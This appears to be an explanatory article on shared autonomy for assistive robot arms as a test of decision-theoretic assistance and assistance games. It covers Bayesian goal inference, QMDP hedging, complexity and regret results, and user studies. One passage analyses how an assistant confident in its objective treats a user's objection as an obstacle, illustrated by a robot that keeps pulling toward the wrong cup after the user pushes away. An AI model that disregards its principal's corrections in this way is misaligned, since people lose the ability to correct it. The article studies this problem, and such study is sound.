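# Shared autonomy as a physical test of decision-theoretic assistance and assistance games

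## The problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden

In shared autonomy, a person and an assisting program control one robot at the same time, in pursuit of the person's goal. Much of the research concerns robot arms for people with limited use of their hands, but engineers have applied the same methods to powered wheelchairs, surgical tools and robots operated from a distance. The person, usually called the user, knows the goal, but the program has to work it out while it helps. AI theorists study a general form of this problem under the names decision-theoretic assistance and assistance games. Some have proposed it as a model of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue what people want from them.

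### Two cups and a joystick

A person in a power wheelchair wants a drink, and there are two cups on the table. They control a robotic arm, which has six joints and a gripper, with a joystick that tilts only forward and back, left and right. The joystick's two axes cannot control the hand's three directions of position and three of orientation at once, so the user presses a button to step through four modes. One mode slides the hand across the table, another raises it and rolls the wrist, a third points the wrist, and a fourth opens and closes the fingers.

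Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, used this layout with twelve wheelchair users. Opening a cabinet door by joystick alone means moving the hand along an arc while turning the wrist, and only 39% of attempts succeeded within five minutes. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, found that even with a three-axis joystick, six able-bodied people spent 17.4% of their time changing mode and did not get significantly faster at it over half an hour. Daily users of such an arm said they often gave up on tasks like eating and left them to caregivers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Point and Go*, cut completion times by 31% with a mode layout that moves the hand in the direction the gripper points, but they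 still describe mode switching as the standard way to control these arms.

A motion planner needs no modes and could bring the hand to either cup. What it lacks is the choice of cup.

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for not simply asking users to state their goal. First, goals often form a continuum, such as where to set an object down or how large a bite to cut, and nobody can state those precisely. Second, earlier studies found that people and machines collaborate worse when the person has to spell everything out. Herlant and colleagues add that interfaces that only let the user pick from a menu of goals are easy to operate but often less satisfying. The user's joystick input therefore both moves the robot arm and provides the evidence about where it should go.

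Some designers let the user choose when the automation starts. In the system that Styler and colleagues tested, the user taps a touchscreen to start an automatic grasp. The researchers call this "shared control" and use "shared autonomy" only for systems in which the software decides when to step in.

### Choice under chance, with one fact missing

The theory needs a few terms. A state describes the situation at one moment: the position of the arm, the positions of the cups. An action is something an agent can do at a step, and its cost is the price of doing it in that state, in seconds or effort. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The value function of a policy gives the total cost still to come, on average, from each starting state. (Many authors count rewards and maximize them, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

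A Markov decision process, or MDP, combines these with the probabilities of moving from state to state, which depend only on the current state and action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) explains that an agent in an MDP may be unsure what its actions will do but always knows what state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent receives only observations that bear on the state, so it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over possible states. A single best guess would not be enough, because it would not record that a robot is lost and should perhaps stop to read a sign.

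For shared autonomy, Javdani and colleagues write x for the visible state, g for the goal, u for the user's action and a for the robot's. The user moves first at each step, and the robot picks a after seeing u. The world then passes to a new state x′ with probability T(x′ | x, u, a), at a cost C_g(x, u, a) that depends on the goal. For each goal, with π standing for the robot's policy, the best achievable value and the value of a single action are

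V_g(x) = min over π of E[ Σ_t C_g(x_t, u_t, a_t) | x_0 = x ]

Q_g(x, u, a) = C_g(x, u, a) + E[ V_g(x′) ]

The second line adds the cost of the current action to the cost of acting as well as possible from the state it leads to. If the robot knew g, it would take the action with the lowest Q_g, and the problem would be an ordinary MDP. Because the robot doesn't know g, the full state is the pair (x, g), in which only g is hidden. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) named this special case the hidden-goal MDP. The belief then reduces to a short list of probabilities b(g), one for each goal.

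In this formulation, the user's input is the observation. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that it assumes the robot has a model of how the world changes, a list of all the candidate goals, and a model of how the user would act to reach each one. All three assumptions are open to challenge, and the third matters most in what follows.

### Reading a push on the joystick

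Bayes' rule turns a push into a new belief. Multiply the old probability of each goal by the chance that a user with that goal would make that push, then rescale so that the results sum to one:

b′(g) = P(u | x, g) b(g) / Σ_h P(u | x, h) b(h)

Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.5 on each cup, and the user pushes left. A user who wants cup A would push left with probability 0.8, and one who wants cup B with probability 0.3. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.40 and 0.15, so the new probability of cup A is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. If the same likelihoods still hold, a second leftward push raises it to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. If left and right are the only possible pushes, a rightward push has likelihood 0.2 under A and 0.7 under B. A user who pushes right by mistake after the first leftward push would therefore lower the probability of cup A from 0.73 to 0.43.

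This rule has hardly changed in a decade. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their version as functionally identical to the earlier ones, but they differ in how they handle the fixed list of goals. As an important precaution, Javdani and colleagues compute the likelihoods only from the user's inputs, not from the arm's actual path, because that path includes the robot's help. If the robot counted its own motion toward cup A as evidence that the user wanted cup A, it would become certain of that goal because of its own help.

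The 0.8 and the 0.3 have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is the Boltzmann-rational user. This modelled person picks better actions with exponentially higher probability. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use the standard form:

P(u | x, g) = exp(β R(u, x, g)) / Σ_v exp(β R(v, x, g))

The sum runs over every action v open to the user. R scores an action for a user with goal g, and in their system that score is the distance gained toward the goal minus a penalty for effort. The parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better action. At β = 0 the pushes are random, so both likelihoods are 0.5 and the belief never changes. Doubling β from the value that produced 0.8 and 0.3 gives 0.94 and 0.16, and the same push then raises the probability of cup A to 0.86. A higher β therefore makes the robot settle on a goal faster, but with a high β the robot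 also treats a tremor as a deliberate push.

No value of β helps when the goals lie in the same direction. Liu and colleagues describe a tissue and a cup that are close together as seen from the hand. Any push toward the tissue is also toward the cup, so it is equally likely under either goal, and the user can push for several seconds without giving the robot any information about which object they want.

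The model also has a weakness that tuning cannot fix. It allows for random error around the best action, but Reddy and colleagues point out that real users err systematically, which can defeat this kind of inference. If a user always steers a little wide of the target, a Boltzmann model will infer a different target. Javdani and colleagues also assume that users steer as if no help were coming, which becomes less plausible the more help users get.

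### Acting while the doubt remains

Finding the best policy for a POMDP is much harder than updating the belief, because a full solution has to consider every input the user might give later and every belief that would follow. In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that exact solution became impractical above roughly fifteen states and fifteen observations. Solvers have come a long way since, but an arm that recomputes its motion fifty times a second still needs a shortcut. The common one is QMDP, which Michael Littman and colleagues introduced in 1995 and which roboticists also call hindsight optimization:

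Q_QMDP(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

The robot scores each action for every goal as if that goal were certain, then averages the scores, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that goal. It takes the action with the lowest average.

In a made-up example, suppose each cup is four seconds away and each action lasts one second. Heading straight for the cup the user wants takes four seconds. Heading for the wrong cup first takes 6.5 seconds in total, because the arm must back out and turn its wrist again. A path between the cups takes 4.5 seconds in total, whichever cup the user wants.

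| Robot's next move | Total if A | Total if B | Average at b(A) = 0.50 | At 0.73 | At 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward A | 4.0 | 6.5 | 5.25 | 4.68 | 4.31 |
| Toward B | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.25 | 5.82 | 6.19 |
| Between the cups | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |

The arm goes between the cups before any push and after the first, then turns toward A after the second. The switch comes at a probability of 0.8. This threshold follows from the costs, so it doesn't have to be chosen separately.

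QMDP's weakness is that each Q_g term assumes the robot will know the goal from the next step on. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs*, a 2025 paper on planning under partial observability, calls this a "strong, crude assumption", under which any drop in uncertainty is incidental. Suppose the robot could also stop for one second and ask what the goal is. QMDP would score asking at five seconds, one to ask and four to reach the cup. It would give idling for one second the same score, because it assumes the robot will know the goal a second later either way.

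Whether the question is worth asking depends on how clearly the user's next pushes will show which cup they want, which the formula cannot account for. If the next push makes the goal clear, moving between the cups does take 4.5 seconds and is faster than asking. If the pushes stay ambiguous, the arm reaches the gap between the cups with its belief unchanged, and the true time rises above 4.5 seconds and perhaps above five.

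Javdani and colleagues accept the flaw but argue that it does little harm in teleoperation. Users steer continuously, so the robot gets information without seeking it, and their inputs differ where the goals call for different motions, which is when the robot needs to tell the goals apart. A robot that sought information might move its hand to wherever the user's reaction would reveal the most, and earlier research suggests that people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as an oracle. The argument is good for a user who keeps steering but weaker for one who lets go of the stick and waits, because the robot's belief about the goal then stops changing while the arm keeps moving.

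### Hedging, deference and the value of information

Assistants built on this theory differ in three behaviours. The first is hedging, which means choosing an action that does well in expectation across several possible goals, such as the path between the cups. The older design, predict-then-act, gives no help until one goal is likely enough. With a threshold of 0.8, it would not help during the first push. Hedging is only possible when one action can serve several goals. Javdani and colleagues draw a hand directly between two objects, where any move toward one is a move away from the other, so no action serves both. If the hand starts further back, moving forward serves both, even when the belief is split evenly.

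Deference means letting the user's command or veto decide even when it conflicts with the assistant's own estimate. The arm that Liu and colleagues built leaves the user's authority at its baseline until the robot's confidence in one goal passes 0.6, then takes over more as confidence grows and the hand nears the target. Yielding only when the robot has little evidence about the goal does not meet this definition of deference. The harder case is when the robot is confident and the user pushes the other way.

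Users may want final control for reasons that task time does not capture. The touchscreen grasp that Styler and colleagues tested saved time and lowered workload, yet five of the twelve participants preferred the plain joystick, six preferred the assisted mode and one liked both. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) had found a preference for full joystick control among ten participants, although it took more mental effort. Both studies used small groups of novices, and the robot helped only when asked, so neither tested a robot that overrides its user. Still, the results suggest that a cost function needs a term beyond time and effort.

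The value of information is the expected gain from learning more about the goal before acting, not counting the time or effort the learning takes. The arm in the example needs four seconds when it knows the goal. At a belief of 0.73, its best move takes at least 4.5 seconds on average, so a perfect answer saves at least half a second on average. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that POMDPs make no distinction between acting and finding out, because every action does some of both. For example, stopping to ask delays the robot, and driving on may reveal a dead end.

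Alignment researchers care about this problem because an assistant that is certain of its objective learns nothing about that objective when a person objects. If the objective is slightly wrong, the assistant treats the objection only as an obstacle. An assistant that is unsure what its principal (the general theory's word for the user) wants has a reason to watch, ask and accept a veto, since each gives it evidence about what it should maximize. Assistance games create this reason by giving the human and the robot a shared payoff that only the human knows. But a robot that starts out unsure can become so confident that one objection doesn't change what it does. In the example, the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 to cup A after three leftward pushes. If the user then pushes right, the probability falls only to 0.84, which is still above the switching point, so the assistance keeps pulling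 toward A.

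## The first decision-theoretic assistants, tested on doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues at Oregon State University tested the hidden-goal model on students playing two computer games, years before Javdani and colleagues applied it to a robot arm. Decision-theoretic assistants already existed before Fern's tests. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (Boger, Poupart and colleagues, 2005) modelled one that prompts people through washing their hands, and professional caregivers judged its policies useful. That assistant's goal was always clean hands, and it had to estimate how responsive the person was.

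In the Oregon model, published in 2007, the assistant does not know the user's goal. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli (2010) worked out how hard it is to compute the best possible help and proved a guarantee for a much simpler rule. The 2014 article by the full group combines the theory with the experiments.

### The parts of a hidden-goal MDP

One of the two games, the doorman domain, shows every part of the model. The user crosses a grid of 49 squares to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold. Each square has four doors, and the user must open a door before walking through it. Doors close after one step. The assistant can also open doors, and it sees everything except which resource the user wants.

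| Part | Meaning | In the doorman game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The visible states | The user's square and which door is open, 245 combinations |
| G | A finite set of possible goals | Wood, food, gold |
| A | The user's actions | Open a door, walk, pick something up (9 in all) |
| A′ | The assistant's actions | Open one of four doors, or do nothing |
| T | The probability of each next state, given state, goal and action | An open door lets the user through, then closes |
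| R | The reward for each state, goal and action | −1 whenever the user has to open a door |
| π | The user's policy: how likely each action is in each state, for each goal | Estimated from play |
| I_S and I_G | The probabilities of each starting state and each goal | Always the centre square; an unknown mix of goals |

Doing nothing is called a "noop", short for "no operation". In the 2007 version, a noop leaves the state unchanged and passes the turn to the user. Its cost is the expected cost of the user's next action. The assistant then observes that action, so a noop also lets it collect evidence.

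The assistant may use the whole history of play to choose its actions, because any earlier move can be evidence of the user's goal. The user's policy depends only on the current state and the goal, and it doesn't have to be a good policy. The user also doesn't take the assistant into account. The user will walk through an open door, since the open door is part of the state, but won't wait for help or choose a move to reveal the goal. Fern and colleagues call such a user "oblivious" and suggest relaxing the assumption in later work.

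Assistance games relax the assumption that the human's policy is fixed. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for instance, what the robot infers from one human action depends on the human's entire policy. A hidden-goal MDP is the special case of an assistance game in which the human's policy is fixed. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, list hidden-goal MDPs as one of the two origins of assistance games.

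### Why the best help is so hard to compute

Fern and Tadepalli proved that finding the best assistant policy is PSPACE-complete even when only the user's goal is hidden, the goal never changes during an episode, and every user action gives evidence about it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and researchers generally expect that no fast method solves all of them.

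The result holds even when the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action has one certain outcome, because the user's behavior in a hidden-goal MDP can still be random. For POMDPs in general, deterministic dynamics reduce the difficulty to NP-complete, a class believed to be easier.

The proof turns a known hard problem into an assistance problem. The hard problem, which is PSPACE-complete, is deciding whether a logical formula with alternating quantifiers is true. Such a formula has the form "for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ such that, for every value of x₃, and so on, all of the clauses C₁ to C_m are true". In the assistance problem, each clause is a possible goal. The user secretly picks a clause at random, and then the user and the assistant take turns setting variables. The user sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the "there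 is" variables. At the end the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 if it is false.

To earn 1 on average, the assistant needs a plan that makes every clause true however the coins fall, and such a plan exists exactly when the formula is true. Any method that always found the best help would therefore also decide whether each formula of this kind is true. With two variables and the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", the assistant can simply set x₂ to the opposite of x₁. With a hundred variables, the plan has to cover 2⁵⁰ sequences of coin tosses.

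The user in this proof gives the assistant no help, because coin tosses reveal nothing about the secret clause until it is too late to act on it. People mostly act in pursuit of their goals. Fern and colleagues call cases like the one in the proof "quite pathological" compared with those that real assistants are likely to meet.

### Offers that cost nothing to refuse

Fern and Tadepalli therefore looked for a narrower class of problems, in which the user is competent and help can do no harm, and called it the helper-action MDP. Each user action a has a matching helper action h, such as opening a door that the user would otherwise have to open. The assistant offers one helper action before each user action. If the user finds the matching a acceptable for the goal, the user takes it and earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise the user does something else, with no bonus or penalty, and the offer has no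 effect on what happens next.

Computing the best policy is still PSPACE-complete here, at least when the environment is random. What the restriction makes possible is a guarantee for a rule that does no planning. The rule keeps a list C(H) of the goals that are still possible given the history H. In state s it offers the action a with the largest value of

I_G( C(H) ∩ G(s, a) )

where G(s, a) is the set of goals for which the user would accept a, and I_G adds up their starting probabilities. Put simply, the assistant offers whatever suits the largest share of the goals not yet ruled out. The rule is "myopic" because it ignores everything after the current offer.

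An all-knowing assistant would have every offer accepted. The regret of any other assistant is the reward it loses by comparison, which is just the number of offers that the user rejects. Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected regret of the myopic rule is at most the entropy of the goal distribution:

expected rejections ≤ Σ_g I_G(g) log₂(1 / I_G(g))

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely.

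The proof uses the fact that each rejection removes at least half of the remaining probability. If the offer suited goals with at least half of that probability, rejecting it rules those goals out, so at most half is left. If the offer suited goals with less than half, the action the user took instead can't suit goals with more probability than the offer did, or the assistant would have offered that action. Only the goals that fit the user's action remain, so less than half is left.

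After n rejections, the surviving goals have a total starting probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so I_G(g) is at most 1/2ⁿ and n is at most log₂(1 / I_G(g)). Averaging this limit over the goals gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals, the first rejection leaves at most four possible goals, the second at most two and the third only one. This identifies the goal, and the user accepts every later offer, so even a session of a hundred steps would contain at most three rejections. If the goals are not equally likely, the limit is lower for the more likely ones. With four goals of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the limits are one, two, three and three rejections, and the average number of rejections is at most 1.75.

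If an assistant assumes the wrong distribution over goals, the bound on its expected rejections rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the assumed one. If it treats all goals as equally likely, the bound is log₂ of the number of goals, whatever the true distribution. No rule can do much better in every case. Fern and Tadepalli describe a path with three forks leading to eight equally likely goals, where every assistant has an even chance of making a wrong offer at each fork and so expects 1.5 rejections. The bound for eight goals is 3, and they left the gap between 1.5 and 3 open. They also note that the entropy is the amount of information the user would need to communicate the goal.

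The logarithm makes the bound strong for short lists of goals but less useful for very long ones. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty goals. If all those houses were equally likely, a bound of this kind would allow over 1,300 rejections, more than the 1,100 cells in the building grid. At that scale, an assistant needs to know beforehand what houses tend to look like.

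The proof also assumes that users reject an offer only when it doesn't suit their goal. In the doorman experiment, some people kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did. If such a person walks past an open door that would have served equally well, the myopic rule eliminates their true goal. The assistants in the experiments instead updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so one unexpected move made a goal less likely without ruling it out.

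### Twelve students and a grid of doors

The subjects in both games were twelve computer science graduate students. The experimenters told them which goal to pursue and hid it from the assistant. They assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed their minds partway, as Fern and colleagues reported in a 2006 workshop version of the work. The hidden-goal MDP can't represent such a change because its goal stays fixed for the whole episode, and the experiment didn't test what happens when a person's goal changes.

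In both games the assistant started from a Boltzmann-rational model of the user. In the doorman game it adjusted this model after every trial. The starting model counted as a set number of imaginary observations, which the person's real moves gradually outweighed. The kitchen game had too many states for such updates, so the assistant kept the default model there. The researchers compared two shortcuts for choosing the assistant's actions. The first was QMDP with a fixed default model of the user. The second, rollout, simulates a single assistant action, lets the simulated user finish alone, and averages the resulting costs over the possible goals.

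| Game | Method | User actions, computed optimum without help | User actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | QMDP | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Kitchen | Rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Kitchen | QMDP | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The researchers compared assisted play with perfect unassisted play, which they computed because data from human subjects were expensive to collect. Real people playing alone would have needed at least as many actions, so the savings are, if anything, underestimated.

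In the doorman game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%, not 100%, because the user always opened the first door. The rollout assistant achieved about 70% of the saving possible with perfect knowledge. Its measured saving rose to 65% when the researchers left out the user's first action. Subjects said they liked being able to take a roundabout path, and the assistant still cut their effort by about half when they did.

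The doorman assistant had the option of doing nothing (a noop) but never took it. Opening a wrong door was scored the same as a noop, so any chance of being right made a door worth opening. Fern and colleagues say only that a wrong door adds no "physical" cost, and a stream of wrong suggestions may still take up the user's attention. Fern and Tadepalli's examples of systems in which the user has the final say include Microsoft's "infamous Paperclip", the animated helper in its Office programs.

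Later models penalize interruptions. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models users who may forget what they have seen, keeps a do-nothing action and has the assistant minimize the penalty for intervening while maximizing the benefit. If each interruption in the doorman game carried a penalty worth 0.3 of a saved door, the assistant should open a door only when the chance that the user will take it is above 30%.

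### A kitchen assistant that may not pour

In the second game, the user cooks one of eight dishes from six ingredients on two shelves. The assistant can act several times in a row, and its turn ends when it chooses a noop. It can open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix, heat and bake. The user can't ignore the results. If the assistant fetches the wrong ingredient, the user has to put it back. The kitchen is therefore a hidden-goal MDP but not a helper-action MDP, and the entropy bound doesn't cover it.

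In the 2006 version of the game, which had seven recipes, the assistant saved users only about 40% of their actions. Fern and colleagues attributed this to most recipes sharing ingredients, so that the user's early moves revealed little, and to a wrong ingredient meaning an extra action for the user, so that the assistant favored doing nothing over fetching the most likely one. In the later version, the QMDP assistant still waited until one recipe was far more probable than the rest, while the rollout assistant stepped in sooner and saved more actions. In 2007 the researchers were still trying to understand why the two differed.

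The designers barred the assistant from pouring ingredients into the bowl because pouring is irreversible. An assistant that minimizes expected cost could in principle avoid bad pours without a ban. If the cost assigned to a spoiled dish is high enough, it will pour only when it is almost certain of the recipe. The ban also protects the user when the assistant's model of the user is wrong, which can make it almost certain of the wrong dish. The experiment can't show how much useful help the ban prevented, because the experimenters didn't count pours as a cost to the user.

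Laidlaw and colleagues saw the same tendency toward inaction in training. In their Minecraft game, a correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, received mostly penalties at first and ended up building little or nothing. Their own algorithm, which learns to predict the goal separately from learning to act, reduced the number of actions a simulated builder took from 200 to 158.

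In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a household helper that uses a small language model to list possible goals with their probabilities. They also recruited twelve people, but measured them working alone as well, and found a speedup of 19.7% with the helper. In simulation the speedup was 19.1%, and it fell to 10.3% when the model could give only its best guess. They attribute the drop to the helper committing too early to a goal that may be wrong, which hedging avoids.

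Controlling a robot arm is more like the kitchen task than the door task. An arm that moves toward the wrong cup has already changed the state, and the user has to steer it back, so a guarantee based only on the number of rejected offers doesn't apply.

### Folders, and how little it helped to look further ahead

The third test used records of real office work. FolderPredictor, a program from the same university, suggests three folders whenever someone opens or saves a file. In *FolderPredictor*, Bao and Dietterich report that it halves the clicks needed to find a file, on average. The first suggestion takes no clicks to reach, and the other two take one click each. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 requests over 226 folders with a simulated user. The simulated user accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the route and otherwise took the best path through the folder tree.

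The original program made one set of suggestions per request, drawn from folders the person had used before and the folders containing them. It reduced the average number of clicks from 2.6 with the Windows default to 1.37. The decision-theoretic version treated a click past the suggestions as evidence and suggested again, and it also gave some probability to folders the person had never opened. Together these changes reduced the average to 1.23 clicks, about 10% fewer than with the original program. Suggesting again reduced it only to 1.34 on its own, and adding the unused folders only to 1.32, so the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. However, most of the improvement over Windows came from the original program, and the simulated user always accepted good help, as the helper-action model assumes.

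All of these assistants chose their actions by shortcuts that ignore the value of information. To measure the effect, the researchers added a search that looks several moves ahead, sampling what the user might do and how the assistant's belief would change. In the doorman game, looking three moves ahead raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but computing time per action rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen, the shortcut saved 63.8% and the deeper searches saved between 62.6% and 64.6%, with no significant difference.

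Even the doorman gain may be overstated, because the researchers tested look-ahead only on simulated users who followed the same policy that the search used to predict them. In 2007 they wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the benefit would hold with real people, whose policies the assistant knows only approximately.

Fern and colleagues explain the shortcuts' success by noting that users reveal their goal as they pursue it, and Javdani and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for teleoperation. This is true of a person walking across a grid to fetch gold, but less so in the kitchen, where recipes share ingredients. The assistants in these experiments also had no way to ask questions. Looking ahead would matter most if they could, though Fern and colleagues expected a small amount of search to be enough.

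## A robot arm that helps before it knows which object the user wants

In the kitchen game, the QMDP assistant waited to help until one recipe was much more likely than the others. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied the same approximation to a robot arm, which could start moving toward the objects before the user touched the joystick. The arm could help earlier because reaching for any object on the table begins with much the same motion, whereas fetching an ingredient helps only with the recipes that use it. Javdani and colleagues later added two user studies, one on eating with a robot arm and one on wrapping gifts next to a robot.

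### One pass through the control loop

The program repeats four steps fifty times a second:

1. It reads the joystick and converts the push into a hand velocity u, as it would without assistance.
2. It updates its belief about the goal from u by Bayes' rule.
3. For each object, it computes the cost of reaching that object from the hand's current position, then averages these costs with the QMDP formula.
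4. It finds the velocity a that lowers the average cost fastest, and moves the hand at u + a.

The system always applies the user's full command and adds the robot's command to it. Many other systems take a weighted average of the two, so the user's share shrinks as the robot's grows.

To keep each pass fast, the researchers wrote a very simple cost function by hand. Each second costs α while the hand is farther than a distance δ from its target. Closer in, the cost falls in proportion to the remaining distance d. For a hand that moves at one unit per second, the total cost of reaching the target is then

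V(d) = α(d − δ/2) if d > δ

V(d) = αd² / (2δ) if d ≤ δ

The slope of this function sets how strongly the robot pulls toward the target. The pull is a constant α far from the target and αd/δ near it, so it weakens as the hand arrives, which makes it easier for the user to adjust the final position. The researchers chose this shape because they had seen people move quickly and steadily toward an object and then slow down to align the hand.

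Most objects allow several grasps, and one ball in the paper's illustrations had 16 acceptable hand poses. The program chooses its own motion using the lowest-cost pose for each object. It interprets the user's push using a "soft" minimum, in which every pose counts a little, because the user may have a different grasp in mind. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell proved that the costs for single poses combine exactly into the cost for the whole object, provided that the outcome of each movement is certain. The program can therefore solve the problem for each pose separately with the formula above.

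When it computes these costs, the program also assumes that the user will let go of the joystick and leave the robot to finish alone. This is usually false, but the program then doesn't have to predict how the user will steer later. As a result, a mistake in the user model can distort the belief about which object the user wants, but not the cost of reaching each object.

The belief depends only on the user's pushes, so the robot's own help doesn't count as evidence. Earlier predictors saved computing time by comparing the hand's starting position with its current one, which works only if nobody but the user moves the hand. Leaving out the robot's motion prevents false confidence, but it doesn't stop the arm. If the user lets go after one push toward cup A, the belief stays at 0.73, but the hand would still end up beside cup A because the average cost is lowest close to the more likely cup.

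### Two goals ahead, or one on each side

Suppose a robot's hand is at (0, 0) and the user is equally likely to want an object at (10, 2) or (10, −2), each about 10.2 units away. Moving one unit straight ahead brings the hand 0.98 units closer to both objects, while waiting until the robot is confident brings it no closer to either. Moving one unit directly toward the upper object brings the hand 1.00 units closer to that object but only 0.92 units closer to the lower one, an average of 0.96.

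At this distance, hedging is only slightly better than guessing but much better than waiting. Its advantage over guessing grows as the hand approaches the goals. At (8, 0), a step straight ahead brings the hand 0.59 units closer to the correct goal on average, compared with 0.41 for a step toward one of the goals. Hedging also adds little distance if the user's intention becomes clear in time. If the hand goes straight to (5, 0) and then turns toward the correct goal, it travels 10.4 units in total, about 2% more than the direct path.

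The arm can move in any direction, so it doesn't have to choose between these two steps. Far from the objects, every goal pulls equally hard, and the robot's velocity is proportional to

Σ_g b(g) n_g

where n_g is an arrow of length one from the hand toward goal g. The length of the sum shows how strongly the robot assists, with 1 as full strength. For two goals, it depends on the probability p of the likelier goal and on the angle θ between either arrow and the line midway between them:

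strength = √( cos²θ + (2p − 1)² sin²θ )

In the example, θ is about 11 degrees. If the hand is instead midway between goals at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), θ is 90 degrees.

| Probability of the likelier goal | Both goals ahead: strength | Both goals ahead: turn toward the likelier goal | Goals on opposite sides: strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.73 | 0.98 | 5° | 0.46 |
| 0.88 | 0.99 | 9° | 0.76 |
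| 0.95 | 1.00 | 10° | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 11° | 1.00 |

When both goals are ahead, the robot assists at nearly full strength whatever its belief, and new evidence changes only the direction of the assistance. When the goals are on opposite sides, no movement helps with both, and assistance toward one cancels assistance toward the other if the robot considers them equally likely. The strength of the assistance is then the difference between the two probabilities, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the more likely goal, so it increases linearly with the robot's confidence.

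Predict-then-act systems that blend commands apply that second pattern everywhere. They predict one goal and mix the user's command with a motion toward it, giving the robot more weight as confidence grows. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell note that their method can be read as blending when the hand is between two goals. Fu and colleagues still described blending as a standard approach in 2026. Their arm gives no help until its confidence in one goal passes 0.8, and even then the robot's weight is only 0.1, so that the user can always override it.

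### Faster grasps, with less feeling of control

For their first study, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell recruited ten people with experience in robotics. Each person steered an arm to a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hedging and once with blending. One joystick moved the hand across the table, another moved it up and down, and a button closed the fingers. Users could not turn the hand themselves, so the robot turned it for them in both conditions.

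The blending method came from 2013 work by Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. It measured confidence by how close the hand was to the nearest target, with zero confidence beyond a set distance. The arm therefore gave no help at the start of a reach, and participants noticed at once when the researchers switched methods.

With hedging, people finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but felt less in control (p = 0.007). Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hedging). With ten people, this lean toward blending was not statistically significant, but it surprised the researchers because users in earlier studies had been willing to trade control for speed. Participants knew that hedging was faster, but one still disliked the feeling that the arm had "a mind of its own".

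The recorded motions suggest why opinions differed. Some people who liked hedging let the arm move mostly on its own and gave input only to steer it toward the right object. One of them never gave any input along the forward axis, because all three objects lay ahead and the arm was already moving that way. People who preferred blending often steered against the assistance. Some of them would have disagreed with the arm's motion even if it had known the correct object, so they were objecting to the path it took. Hedging lets the robot help before it knows the goal, but the robot still needs a cost function that matches how a particular person likes to move.

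These results also count against the assumption that users steer as if they had no help, since at least one participant changed strategy when the arm helped. If a user stops pushing forward because the arm is already moving that way, the predictor can infer little about the goal from the lack of a forward push.

### Turning the fork before choosing the bite

The second study used a harder task and equipment close to what people with disabilities use. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people and got usable data from 22. Each person used a two-axis joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The user then held down a button, and the robot lowered the fork, speared the bite and served it. Everyone made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, hedging, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite itself.

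At the start of each attempt, the fork didn't point down. Turning it by joystick meant stepping through the modes, which was the slowest and most tedious part of the task. Every bite needed the fork at the same angle, so turning it revealed nothing about the user's choice. This is the easiest case for a hedging robot, because one action is best for every goal. The robot turned the fork and moved it toward the plate, and many users hardly touched the joystick until the fork was near the food. Eight of the 22 users never changed mode in any of their hedging trials.

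The blending arm gave no help 69% of the time because its predictor was not confident enough. The predictor took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach the required confidence. One participant said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me." With hedging, users took 18.5 seconds on average to position the fork, so a typical hedging trial ended well before the blending arm would have started to help.

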